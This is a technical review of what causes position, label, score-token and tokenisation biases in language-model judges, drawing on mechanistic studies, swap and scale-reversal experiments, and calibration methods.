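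Training can spread the influence of recent text over more than the last token. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each layer of ten trained models mixes attention into the residual stream. They used this to predict how much each input token should influence the next-token prediction, then compared the predicted influence with the influence measured from gradients. On average, the predicted influence would have to move by 9% of the prompt's length to match the measured influence, compared with 62% for a prediction that ignored residual connections. When they strengthened or weakened the attention output in six models, the theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

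In this account, the mask pushes influence towards early tokens, while residual connections and any position encoding that favours nearby text push it towards recent ones. Which answer gains in a judge prompt then depends on the balance between these effects, which differs between models. The measurements support the second premise, but they are averages over many inputs, mostly 256-token passages of web text. Nobody in this work measured how much each of two competing answers influences a verdict.

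### A mask that favours nearby tokens

*Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the theorem. It proves that the causal mask alone, without position encoding or learned weights, can make a token attend more to its neighbours.

The proof starts with unit-length token vectors that all have the same average similarity to one another. In the first layer, each token adds to its own vector a weighted average of itself and the tokens before it. Later tokens average over more vectors, which partly cancel, so their results are shorter. Normalisation then stretches all the results to the same length, the later ones most. If the original vectors are unrelated, the fourth token's second-layer scores for tokens 1, 2 and 3 are 0.116, 0.133 and 0.145. The differences are small but always favour the nearer token.

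Kim and colleagues study the attention scores inside a single layer, whereas Wu and colleagues trace where the information came from after all layers. A token can attend mostly to its neighbours and still end up with mostly early content, because the neighbours already contain that content. Suppose the first layer of the three-token example spreads attention evenly, and in the second layer the last token gives weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to tokens 1, 2 and 3. The last token gives itself the most weight, but its final content is 52% token 1, 32% token 2 and 17% token 3. Herasimchyk and colleagues draw the same distinction about a later paper by the *Behind RoPE* team. At a realistic depth, strong enough local preferences could still outweigh the accumulation of early content, so the theorem isn't enough to predict what a particular judge will do.

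Trained models only partly fit this account. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that recent tokens became more important with depth in all the models tested, until the last layer relied almost entirely on the token just before the prediction. The earliest tokens were most important in early layers. Early content could still accumulate with depth, as the theorem implies, if the recent vectors that late layers use already contained it.

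In *Behind RoPE*, Kim and colleagues also measured average attention scores in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, and subtracted the part that depends only on the distance between two tokens. If RoPE were the only source of position information, nothing systematic should have remained. But a pattern did remain, on a scale of −1 to 1, compared with a range of about −10 to 10 for typical scores. A difference of 1 in the score multiplies the relative attention weight by about 2.7. So moving an answer changes how the model attends to it even if its distance from the verdict stays the same. The team leaves open whether this affects performance.

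### Attention sinks

In many trained models, attention heads put a large share of their attention on the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. This pattern does not by itself show that judges attend most to the first answer.

The first token in a judge prompt usually marks the start of the text or belongs to the instructions. It stays in place when the answers swap positions, so an attention sink there can't favour either answer directly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes sink tokens as carrying almost no meaning and gives two competing interpretations of them. One is that a head attends to the sink when no other token is useful. The other is that the model stores information there for later layers to use, in which case the sink carries information other than the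 token's own meaning.

The mask seems to help create sinks. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector never mixes with others in the early layers. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) identifies this as a contributing cause, regardless of which token comes first. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that model to a match between learned query biases and the encoding of the first position. GPT-2 doesn't use RoPE, so the mechanism may differ in newer models.

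Sinks could still affect order bias indirectly. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the sink has only 10% left for both answers, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that sinks bias individual heads towards nearby tokens. In the most relevant intervention, *Lost in the Middle* (2025) disrupted whole attention layers that contained sinks while a model recalled a list. Recall fell across the entire list, and most for the first item. The disruption was too broad to show that sinks specifically produce the preference for early items.

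### From influence to a verdict

Greater influence is not the same as an advantage, and this is the weakest point in the architectural argument. Suppose a judge subtracts one weighted assessment from another:

preference for the first answer = w₁q₁ − w₂q₂

where q is an answer's quality, positive if good and negative if bad, and w is its influence on the verdict. Let w₁ be 0.6 and w₂ be 0.4. If both answers are equally good, with q = 1, the judge prefers the first by 0.2. If both are equally bad, with q = −1, it prefers the second by 0.2, because the faults of the first answer count for more.

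Unequal influence alone would therefore produce a bias that reverses between pairs of strong answers and pairs of weak ones. A judge that favours the first answer in both cases must also have learned to associate that position, or its label, with winning. Measuring the position preference separately on the two kinds of pairs would test this.

Attention seems more closely linked to position bias when models retrieve an item than when they choose one, because more attention to the right item helps a model find it. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) had models look up one value in a list of 50 key–value pairs, and attributed much of the position bias in their performance to biased attention weights. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) had models choose from as many as 160 candidates. Most chose disproportionately from the beginning of the list,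 even though the distribution of attention varied a great deal between models and list lengths. Reversing the numbers on the candidates did not remove the preference, so order mattered more than numbering.

The mask also allows the first answer to change how the judge interprets the second, but not the reverse. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a possible example in recent frontier models, which had to choose between an original machine-learning experiment and a version with a planted flaw. The models often chose correctly in only one of the two orders. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was right in one order only, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time. It could recognise the flaw, but whether it did depended on the order. The paper hypothesises that reading the flawed text first distorts the model's expectations about the original. Showing the original second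 also made models reason for longer and report less confidence.

### PINE

Wang and colleagues tested the role of the mask and the position encoding by removing the order information that they supply. Their method, PINE (position-invariant inference), needs no retraining. It changes the attention calculation in every layer and head:

1. Tokens in each answer can attend to the other answer as well as their own. Within an answer, tokens still attend only to earlier ones, so the model can follow the word order.
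2. For each token doing the attending, PINE computes attention without position encoding and averages it over each answer's length. This gives the answer an importance score.
3. PINE assigns new positions. An answer treats itself as the last one, and places the others before it in order of importance. Tokens after the answers, such as the request for a verdict, treat the most important answer as the nearest.

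None of these steps uses the original order of the answers, so the order can't affect the result. The team proves this layer by layer, then tests PINE on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The table shows percent accuracy on the pairs that involve reasoning. The fourth column is the mean of the second and third.

| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Mean of both orders | Random order | PINE |
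|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 50.3 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
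| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 91.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE gained 8 to 10 percentage points over random order in most cases, but four of the nine judges had gains in that range. Across all nine, gains ran from 0.8 to 11.7 points. On the full RewardBench the gains were smaller, and Qwen1.5-72B lost a point.

For four judges, accuracy was lower when each pair was shown in a random order than in either fixed order. This is puzzling, because random ordering should give an accuracy close to the mean of the two fixed orders. Measured against that mean instead of the random-order accuracy, PINE's average gain on reasoning falls from 7.1 points to about 3.6, and for Llama-3-8B it almost disappears. PINE still does well for a method that changes how a trained model attends, but the 7.1-point gain probably overstates the benefit of removing order bias.

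Removing order bias doesn't by itself make a judge more accurate. The team also tested an earlier method that blocks attention between the answers and gives them the same positions. This also makes the verdict independent of order, but Llama-3-8B scored only 56.5% with it. PINE's advantage over this method must come from letting the judge compare the answers properly.

PINE shows that order information reaches the verdict through the mask and the position encoding, but it doesn't show that they create the preference. The proof works for any weights, so PINE would also remove a bias that the judge had learned from training examples in which the better answer usually came first.

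### Cutting attention between the answers

A less prominent experiment in the same paper is more informative about the cause. The team blocked attention between the two answers but kept RoPE and the original positions. Neither answer's vectors could then contain information from the other, which removed the mask's unequal treatment of the two. The final position could still attend to both answers, at different distances. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the judge was on reasoning pairs when the better answer came first.

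| Judge | Normal attention | No attention between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +14.3 | −23.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +7.8 | +16.6 |

Blocking attention from the second answer to the first reversed Llama's preference and doubled Qwen's. This attention must therefore push Llama's verdict towards the first answer, while it pushes Qwen's slightly towards the second. Without it, Llama favours the second, nearer answer, as one would expect if RoPE favoured nearby text, but Qwen favours the first, more distant one.

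Both models use a causal mask and RoPE, so neither component has a fixed effect on the verdict. The comparison is limited because neither judge had been trained to work with blocked attention, and accuracy fell in most conditions. A preference for the label "A" would also persist after the change and could account for part of Qwen's result.

### Looking for heads and hidden dimensions

If learned weights determine the direction of the bias, researchers should be able to find the components responsible for it. The clearest candidate outside judging is a single dimension of the residual stream. *Mitigate Position Bias* identified dimensions whose values rise or fall steadily with a token's position, and changed the position bias in retrieval by scaling one of them. But a model can do well at retrieval by attending to a single item, and the same dimension may not control how it compares two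 answers.

Studies of choices between two options are closer to pairwise judging. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, look for the internal origins of position bias in Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) choosing between two financial options. Li and Gao, in *Anchored Answers*, do the same for GPT-2's strong preference for the first option in multiple-choice questions. The first option is always labelled "A", so the modules they identify could be responding to the letter rather than the position.

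Early layers are worth examining as a possible source of order bias. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises work from 2025 in which these layers played a critical role in determining which positions receive attention.

There is little evidence on judges themselves. Xu and colleagues write in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that they know of no earlier work that systematically mapped a judge's scoring biases in its activations. Feldhus and colleagues found that the three attention heads shared by Gemma-3-12B's two grammar circuits consistently pass information to the position where the model gives its answer. A patching experiment on order bias could sensibly start with these heads.

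### Same design, opposite preferences

The main objection to the architectural explanation is that models with nearly the same design favour different positions. Some judge models favour the first rubric level and others the last, and they differ in the same way over answers. In the PINE experiments, Qwen1.5-4B was almost 20 points more accurate on reasoning pairs when the better answer came second, while Qwen1.5-7B was 8 points more accurate when it came first.

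Depth can't explain this difference. The theorem predicts that deeper models prefer early text more strongly, but the 4B model has 40 layers and the 7B model has 32. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025), which tested models in five languages, also found that the bias depended mainly on the model and that Qwen favoured late positions.

The size of the bias also varies. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reversed the order of answers for several judges with 7 billion parameters. The accuracy of RRM-7B changed by 46.2 points on one benchmark, and the accuracy of two versions of RM-R1-7B changed by 11.9 and 9.9 points on another. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found in its tests that Gemma 4 favoured the first item, but about five times as strongly with some prompt wordings as with others.

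Defenders of the architectural explanation can reply that architecture creates the sensitivity to order and learned weights set its direction. The mathematics of RoPE allows this, since the learned angle ψ determines whether a head favours near or distant text. The experiment that blocked attention between answers also supports it. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) makes a similar division in theory, in which training determines which positions gain or lose influence, while the residual path separately favours recent text.

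This reply is plausible, but it gives up much of the original claim. If learned weights can produce a bias in either direction, then from a judge's causal mask and RoPE we can predict only that order might matter, which is true of nearly every language model. The architecture would explain more if it made one direction easier to learn than the other.

Besides the balanced training described above, Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on lists in which the correct item was always first or always last. Networks with a causal mask and no position encoding learned to favour the first place but not the last. With RoPE added, they could learn either preference. These results suggest that the mask made a preference for early items easier to learn, and that the position encoding increased the training data's influence on which position the network favoured. A comparable test for judges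 would train the same model on answer pairs in balanced order, with and without changes to the mask, and measure which position each version favours.

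## Option labels, score numbers and tokenisation

In an ordinary pairwise prompt, the first answer is also labelled "A", so a judge that favours it may be responding to the letter rather than the position. Pointwise judges have a similar problem with numbers, because a score token such as "4" had many other uses in the training data.

Discussions of these effects often run together three ideas:

- Tokenisation: one tokeniser may treat "10" as a single token, while another splits it into "1" and "0".
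- Token priors: a judge might lean towards "4" whatever the rubric says a 4 means.
- Learned meanings: a judge may associate a label with a level of quality, as in "higher is better".

The three explanations predict different results. If the rubric redefines 4 as "poor", a judge with a prior for "4" will still produce too many 4s. A judge that has learned that higher is better will still tend to give good answers high numbers and bad answers low ones. If tokenisation is responsible, splitting the same characters into different tokens should change the score.

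### Separating a label from a position

Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y. On its merits X has an advantage of 0.4 in log-odds. Whichever answer comes first gains 0.3, and whichever carries the label "A" gains 0.6. If Y has a bonus, it counts against X. An experimenter can combine order and label in four ways:

| Position of X | Label of X | Sum | Log-odds of choosing X | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
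| First | A | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.6 | 1.3 | 79% |
| Second | B | 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.6 | −0.5 | 38% |
| First | B | 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Second | A | 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.6 | 0.7 | 67% |

An ordinary swap covers only the top two rows. Half the difference between them is 0.9, which is the position bonus and the label bonus added together, and nothing in those two rows shows how to divide it. With all four rows, the experimenter can recover each effect:

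quality = (1.3 − 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.4

position = [(1.3 + 0.1) − (−0.5 + 0.7)] / 4 = 0.3

label = [(1.3 + 0.7) − (−0.5 + 0.1)] / 4 = 0.6

Because there are four measurements and only three unknowns, we can check whether the effects simply add up. If they do, the measurements for the two layouts that list A before B should have the same sum as those for the two that list B before A, and here both sums are 0.8. Different sums would mean that the judge distinguishes X from Y better with one label order than with the other. That could easily happen, because prompts rarely list B before A.

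Most swap experiments on judges, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, cover only the top two rows. The rubric experiment by Xu and colleagues separated label from position, but its estimate of how strongly a judge favours each score still mixes a token prior with leniency, since a lenient judge will also give many 4s.

### What multiple-choice tests found

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made a large early attempt to separate the effects of option labels from those of position. (This Zheng is not the lead author of the MT-Bench study.) They tested 20 models on exam questions instead of judging tasks. Moving every correct answer to option A raised Llama-30B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of questions in 57 subjects, from 53.1% to 68.2%. Moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%.

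To measure the bias, they computed how often a model answered correctly when the right option was A, when it was B, and so on, and took the standard deviation of those rates. A model with no preference for a letter or position should have a spread near zero. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, on MMLU:

| Option labels | Spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5.5 | 67.2% |
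| The same letters in shuffled order | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Shuffling the letters barely reduced the bias. A pure position preference should have averaged out, because "B" could then label an option in any position. Removing the letters reduced the bias by about four fifths, and the team concluded that token bias was a main cause and that position played a smaller, irregular part.

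But removing the letters also changed how the models answered, which could account for some of the reduction in bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to write out its chosen option, and for open models the team compared the probabilities of the options' full text, adjusted for length. Position also seemed to matter more in some models than in others. Without letters, Llama-30B still had a pronounced bias, and the bias of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B rose slightly on two of the three benchmarks, which could happen if their letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

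Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe. It assumes that the probability a model gives a label is proportional to

(prior for the label) × (belief that the option's content is correct)

PriDe estimates the prior by moving the option contents through the letters on a small share of the questions, then divides it out of the model's answers to the rest. The letters stay in order, so this prior includes any preference for a position, as the team acknowledges. In the two-answer example, it would be 0.9. This estimate is enough to correct the bias, but it can't show how much of the bias comes from the letters and how much from their positions.

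*Look at the Text* (2024) objected that earlier studies had measured only the probabilities of the first token. It compared these with the answers that instruction-tuned models write out, and concluded that the models are more robust than the first-token probabilities suggest. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoid option D, but noted that its design couldn't show whether they avoid the letter or the position. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) measured how answers vary over all possible orders of the options, which captures letter and position preferences together.

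*Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) did vary the labels, comparing options lettered A to D with options lettered D to A in models that read images as well as text. On easy questions, the models' choices were fairly balanced. On hard ones, "C" dominated in the usual layout and the models chose "D" too often when it came first, although one of the three models stayed close to the true distribution. Models with a fixed preference for "C" should have kept choosing it after the reversal, while a fixed preference for the third position should have led them to "B". The letter and the position must therefore have interacted, so the simple sum in the two-answer example would not describe these models.

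### GPT-2's preference for "A"

If a label preference comes from a token prior, some component of the model should raise that label's logit almost regardless of the options. In *Anchored Answers* (2024), Li and Gao looked for such components in the four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). They used only questions whose correct answer was not A. GPT-2 Large still chose A at least 97% of the time on each of five datasets, while GPT-2 Small chose it 32% to 63% of the time.

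Their analysis treats an MLP's output as a weighted sum:

MLP(h) = Σₙ kₙ(h) vₙ

The value vectors vₙ are fixed after training, and the weights kₙ depend on the current input h. Applying the logit lens to each weighted vector shows which tokens it promotes. In GPT-2 Large, one vector near the end of the network met the criterion for favouring "A" on all five datasets, and the tokens it promoted most included "A", "An" and "Aires". The MLPs in the last layer or two raised the correct letter more than "A", but not by enough to reverse the result.

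Li and Gao also identified attention heads that raised the logit of "A". In an example from GPT-2 Small, two of these heads attended more to the "A" in the list of options than to the correct "B". All of this evidence is observational, so the team also edited the model. They replaced each suspect vector with

v − u(A) + 8 u(other letter)

where u is the stored output vector for a letter. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% in many cases. With one edited vector, GPT-2 Small correctly answered every question in its evaluation set from ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions.

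A model with 124 million parameters is unlikely to have learned all those answers. The paper describes the letters that replace "A" as the correct choices, so the edit probably supplied the answer as well as removing the bias. The experiment shows that changing this vector can control the output, but not how much of the original bias came from the vector. Subtracting u(A) without adding another letter would have been a better test.

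The team also tried swapping a head's attention to "A" with its attention to the correct letter. For one head in GPT-2 Medium, on one dataset, this corrected over 90% of the answers. In most other cases it corrected few or none.

Two details suggest that the letter "A" itself mattered, although it was also always the first option. The suspect vectors directly promote "A" and related tokens, and the bias persisted when the team filled the options with random characters or words. But the weights kₙ(h) could still depend on the options' positions.

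No replication in larger models seems to have followed. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) studies a related part of the process and contrasts two kinds of attention head that act at the final position. "Correct letter heads", which Lieberum and colleagues described in 2023 in DeepMind's Chinchilla model, attend to the label tokens and retrieve the letter of the option the model has already chosen. "Decision heads" attend mainly to the end of each option's text and help to make the choice. If judges work the same way, which is still a hypothesis, a label preference could arise when the model retrieves the letter, even if it compared the contents fairly.

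### Reversing the scale

An experimenter can keep number labels and change what they mean. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *Behind RoPE*, redefined 1 as the best score and 5 as the worst in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. A judge that follows the rubric should then give a 1 to an answer that it previously gave a 5. To compare the two scales, the team subtracted each reversed score from 6, or from 11 on a ten-point scale.

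They ran seven judges at temperature 0 on five benchmarks, with the normal scale twice and the reversed scale once. Their measure is

deficit = (agreement between the two normal runs) − (agreement between a normal and a reversed run)

where agreement is the share of identical scores. A positive deficit means that reversing the scale changed more scores than repeating the prompt did. These are the figures for five of the judges on SummEval, with the deficits calculated before rounding:

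| Judge | Normal scale twice | Normal and reversed | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

In the repeat run, Gemma-4-31B nearly always gave the same scores under the same prompt, so its disagreement after the scale was reversed is mostly not random. Comparing only the two scales would make Gemma and GPT-5.4 look almost equally robust.

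The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and zero in the other. It exceeded the team's margin of two points in 30 combinations, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval lay above zero. Deficits did not consistently shrink with model size, and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had larger ones than the 27-billion-parameter model on four of the five benchmarks.

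Another possible explanation is that an unfamiliar scale makes judges' scores noisier. Kim and colleagues tested this by running the normal and reversed prompts twice each with GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval. The two reversed runs agreed on 86.6% of scores and the two normal runs on 90.2%, but a normal and a reversed run agreed on only 65.0%. Extra noise therefore explains little of the gap for this judge.

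This is good evidence that judges are sensitive to the direction of the numbers, but several causes could produce it:

- The judge may have a prior for high or low digits.
- It may have learned that higher is better, and follow that association instead of the rubric.
- It may misapply an unusual instruction in some consistent way.
- Reversing the meanings can also move them. If the numbers keep their order in the prompt, the description of an excellent answer now comes before that of a poor one, so a preference for rubric positions could contribute.

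A measure of agreement can't distinguish these causes because it ignores the direction of each change, which would help to separate them. If a judge has a prior for large digits, reversing the scale should lower its converted scores for all answers. If it has learned that higher is better, the reversal should lower the scores of strong answers and raise those of weak ones. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have separated the causes, and they didn't examine the judges' activations. Even a clear pattern in the direction of the changes wouldn't show whether the effect arises while the model assesses the answer or in the output branches that turn its assessment into a number.

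The size of the deficit also depended on what the judge was scoring. For six of the seven judges, it was smallest on SummEval's consistency criterion (whether the source article supports the summary's claims) and largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that a judge relies more on the numbers when it has no outside text to check against. Safety is an exception, with a large deficit despite fairly explicit criteria.

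Averaging a normal and a reversed score usually improved agreement with human ratings or known answers compared with a single run. But averaging any two runs can reduce noise. When the team also averaged two normal runs and two reversed runs, the mixed average didn't clearly beat both in any of 20 tests. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the errors from the two directions are equal and opposite.

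### Asking a judge for random numbers

A more direct way to look for a token prior is to ask for a number when there is nothing to judge. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five open models for random numbers within a scoring range. They averaged the resulting probabilities over ten wordings of the request and called the result P(y), where y is a possible score. If U(y) is the probability that every score would have without any preference, the correction is

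B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y)

They add λB(y) to the logit of each score, choosing the strength λ on separate data, and then compute the expected score.

The earlier judge gives the scores 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. Suppose that, when asked for a random number, it chooses 4 with probability 0.40 and each other number with probability 0.15. With λ = 1, the correction halves the weight of "4" and multiplies every other weight by 1.33. After rescaling, "3" has a probability of 0.42 and "4" has 0.23. The stated score falls from 4 to 3, and the expected score falls from 3.63 to 3.49.

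The team tested two versions, a plain request for a random number and one that followed the instructions for the judging task. They compared both with contextual calibration, an older method that measures a model's preferences by replacing the text being judged with a placeholder such as "N/A". The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100.

| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Random number | Random number with task |
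|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of responses | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Similarity of sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

The biggest gain, on sentence similarity, came mostly from one model. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.45 to 47.0 with the task included, while the other four models improved by about two points on average. The method may greatly improve a judge whose scores are nearly useless, but it does much less for one that already works.

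Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured the lowest and highest, and Qwen and Mistral often chose 1. The result for Prometheus fits Vasava and Jiang's observation that its intermediate layers favour a 5 before the final rating forms. Adding the task instructions changed the measured preferences considerably, so a model's prior for each number seems to depend on the task in the prompt rather than being fixed.

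The correction's failure on helpfulness is the most informative result. Four of the five models gave most responses a 3 on a scale of 0 to 4, although the most common human score was 4. But these models did not favour 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. Their overuse of 3 in judging must have had a cause other than a preference for the number itself, such as a tendency to avoid the top score or weak judgment. Asato and colleagues attribute it to the models' limited ability.

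The right strength was also hard to choose. Raising the upper limit on λ from 1 to 10 lowered the average for summaries with the task included from 38.0 to 31.4, because the best value on the development data did not carry over to the test data.

Correcting for number preferences often helps, which is some evidence that they affect scores. But the correction might help for another reason, such as spreading out a distribution that was too narrow. Shuffling the values of B(y) among the numbers and applying the correction again would test this. If the shuffled correction worked as well, the gains would not depend on the particular preferences.

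### When the same text splits differently

None of the experiments so far changes only how text splits into tokens. The closest is *Mind the Gap* (2025), which examined the space before the answer in multiple-choice questions. If the prompt ends in "Answer:", the model's next token is the space and letter together, but if the prompt already includes the space, the next token is the letter alone. The finished text is the same either way, but Llama 3.1 has separate tokens for "D" with and without the space.

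All 15 models in the study were more accurate on MMLU when the space and letter formed one token, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.9%. The largest gain was over 11%, for Qwen2.5-72B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The choice of tokenisation also changed which model came top on MMLU.

Tokenisation can therefore affect a model's choices even when the text is the same. However, the comparison changed both the last token of the prompt and the token that gives the answer. Tokenisers also normally merge a space with the letter after it, so the poorer results may come from the unfamiliar context of a separate space. *Mind the Gap* measured accuracy and calibration, not a preference for particular letters, and did not test judges. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, the accuracy gain shrank to half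 a point and was no longer significant. Judges that write feedback first may therefore be less affected.

When the options had numbers instead of letters, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was the same either way. Its tokeniser keeps the space separate from the digit, so both prompts led to the same final token. This is reassuring for single-digit scores, but it also means that a space token normally comes between "Score:" and the digit. Reading the digit probabilities straight after the colon therefore measures them where a digit doesn't normally come. That might explain why Llama's uncorrected scores were so poor in the random-number study, where some prompts end in "Score:", but the study doesn't test this.

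How tokenisation can cause a wrong verdict is clearer when scores have several digits. On a scale of 1 to 10, a tokeniser that separates digits gives the worst and best scores, 1 and 10, the same first token. Suppose a judge's first token is "1" with a probability of 0.20, "7" with 0.10, and "8" and "9" with 0.35 each, and that "0" follows the "1" in 95% of cases. The correct expected score is 8.56, but reading only the first token gives 6.85.

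That is a mistake in reading the probabilities, but splitting can also change the score that the judge writes. Suppose a judge scoring from 0 to 100 gives probabilities of 0.15 each to 72, 75 and 78, and 0.30 to 85, with the remaining 0.25 spread thinly over scores below 70. If each number is one token, greedy decoding gives 85. If each digit is a separate token, the same probabilities give "7" a total of 0.45 as the first digit, against 0.30 for "8", so greedy decoding gives a score in the seventies.

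There is little evidence of how often this happens. The deficits Kim and colleagues reported on a ten-point scale ranged from 6.7 to 33.3 points, and most were larger than those on five-point scales. But exact agreement is harder to reach when there are more possible scores, so the comparison doesn't show that the two digits of "10" cause any trouble.

Results with Roman numerals and letter grades are even harder to interpret. "III" or "VIII" may take more than one token, "I" is also a common English word, and both kinds of label are less common than digits as scores. Replacing digits with Roman numerals therefore changes how the label is split into tokens, its prior probability and perhaps its learned meaning, all at once. We can't attribute the flip rates that Li and colleagues measured for renamed scores to any one of these changes.

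### Languages that need more tokens

Tokenisers split some languages into many more pieces than others, so the same answer can have many more tokens in Hindi than in English. If the number of tokens affects a judge, its scores should differ between languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that they do, using the same questions and answers in 23 languages, with professional translations. It tested four prompted judges and four reward models, which are trained to output a single number for how good a response is.

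The prompted judges gave the Hindi answers an average of 3.71 out of 5, the English ones 3.25 and the Italian ones 3.20. Among the reward models, scores rose as a language's share of web text fell, with a Spearman correlation of −0.81. The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. It was almost undetectable in pairwise tests, because both answers in a pair are in the same language and their scores rise about equally.

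Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge gives higher scores when it is less certain. They measured uncertainty for the reward models by adding up the surprise of each token in an answer, which is the negative logarithm of the token's probability under the reward model's base model. Languages with a higher total had higher average scores (correlation 0.81).

They used the total because the average surprise per token was nearly the same in every language, while the total varied by a factor of 2.6. The total is the average multiplied by the number of tokens, so the number of tokens must vary by roughly the same factor. Across languages, their measure of uncertainty is therefore close to a token count, and the correlation fits a tokenisation effect about as well as it fits uncertainty.

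Zhou and colleagues also used measures that don't rely on token probabilities. For two of the prompted judges, they measured how much five sampled judgments disagreed, and this disagreement correlated with average scores across languages at 0.68 and 0.65. These results support the role of uncertainty but don't rule out tokenisation, since dividing a text into many small pieces could itself make a judge less certain.

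Some evidence is against a simple effect of token count. Within one language, longer answers generally have a higher total surprise, so if more tokens raised the score, answers with a higher total should score higher. On the two sets of chat questions, they mostly scored lower. This isn't decisive, because longer answers may also have been worse. Language still predicted the scores after the team controlled for total surprise, so neither uncertainty nor token count, as measured here, explains the whole difference between languages.

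The scoring experiments used the rejected answer from each pair, which suggests another explanation. A judge that is weaker in Hindi than in English may miss faults that it would detect in English, and so score a bad answer too highly. Comparing the shift for rejected answers with the shift for preferred ones would help to test this.

The study compares languages using the models' existing tokenisers. Languages also differ in script, grammar and amount of training data, so the comparison does not test tokenisation as a cause. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of token splitting on a judge's scores. An experimenter could do this by giving one judge an identical answer twice, once with the usual tokens and once with some words split into smaller tokens. The unusual split might disrupt the judge's scoring for other reasons, so a stronger version would train two otherwise identical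 judges with different tokenisers.

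## Cues and reference scores in the prompt

A judging prompt may include text besides the answer, the rubric and the instructions, such as a note about what other reviewers thought, the name of the answer's author, or a score from an earlier round. If this extra text changes the score given to the same answer, the judge has a context-dependent bias. This bias is harder to identify than an order effect, because the extra text may contain real information about the answer's quality.

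### When a cue is evidence

Suppose a note below an answer reads "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". If 70% of answers are good, and such a note appears below 10% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, then the probability that an answer with this note is good is

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.37

A judge that can't check the answer should lower its score because of the note, but one that can, for example by redoing the arithmetic, should hardly change it. In an experiment the note carries no information, because the researchers attach it to good and bad answers alike. But the judge can't detect this, so a lower score isn't necessarily unreasonable.

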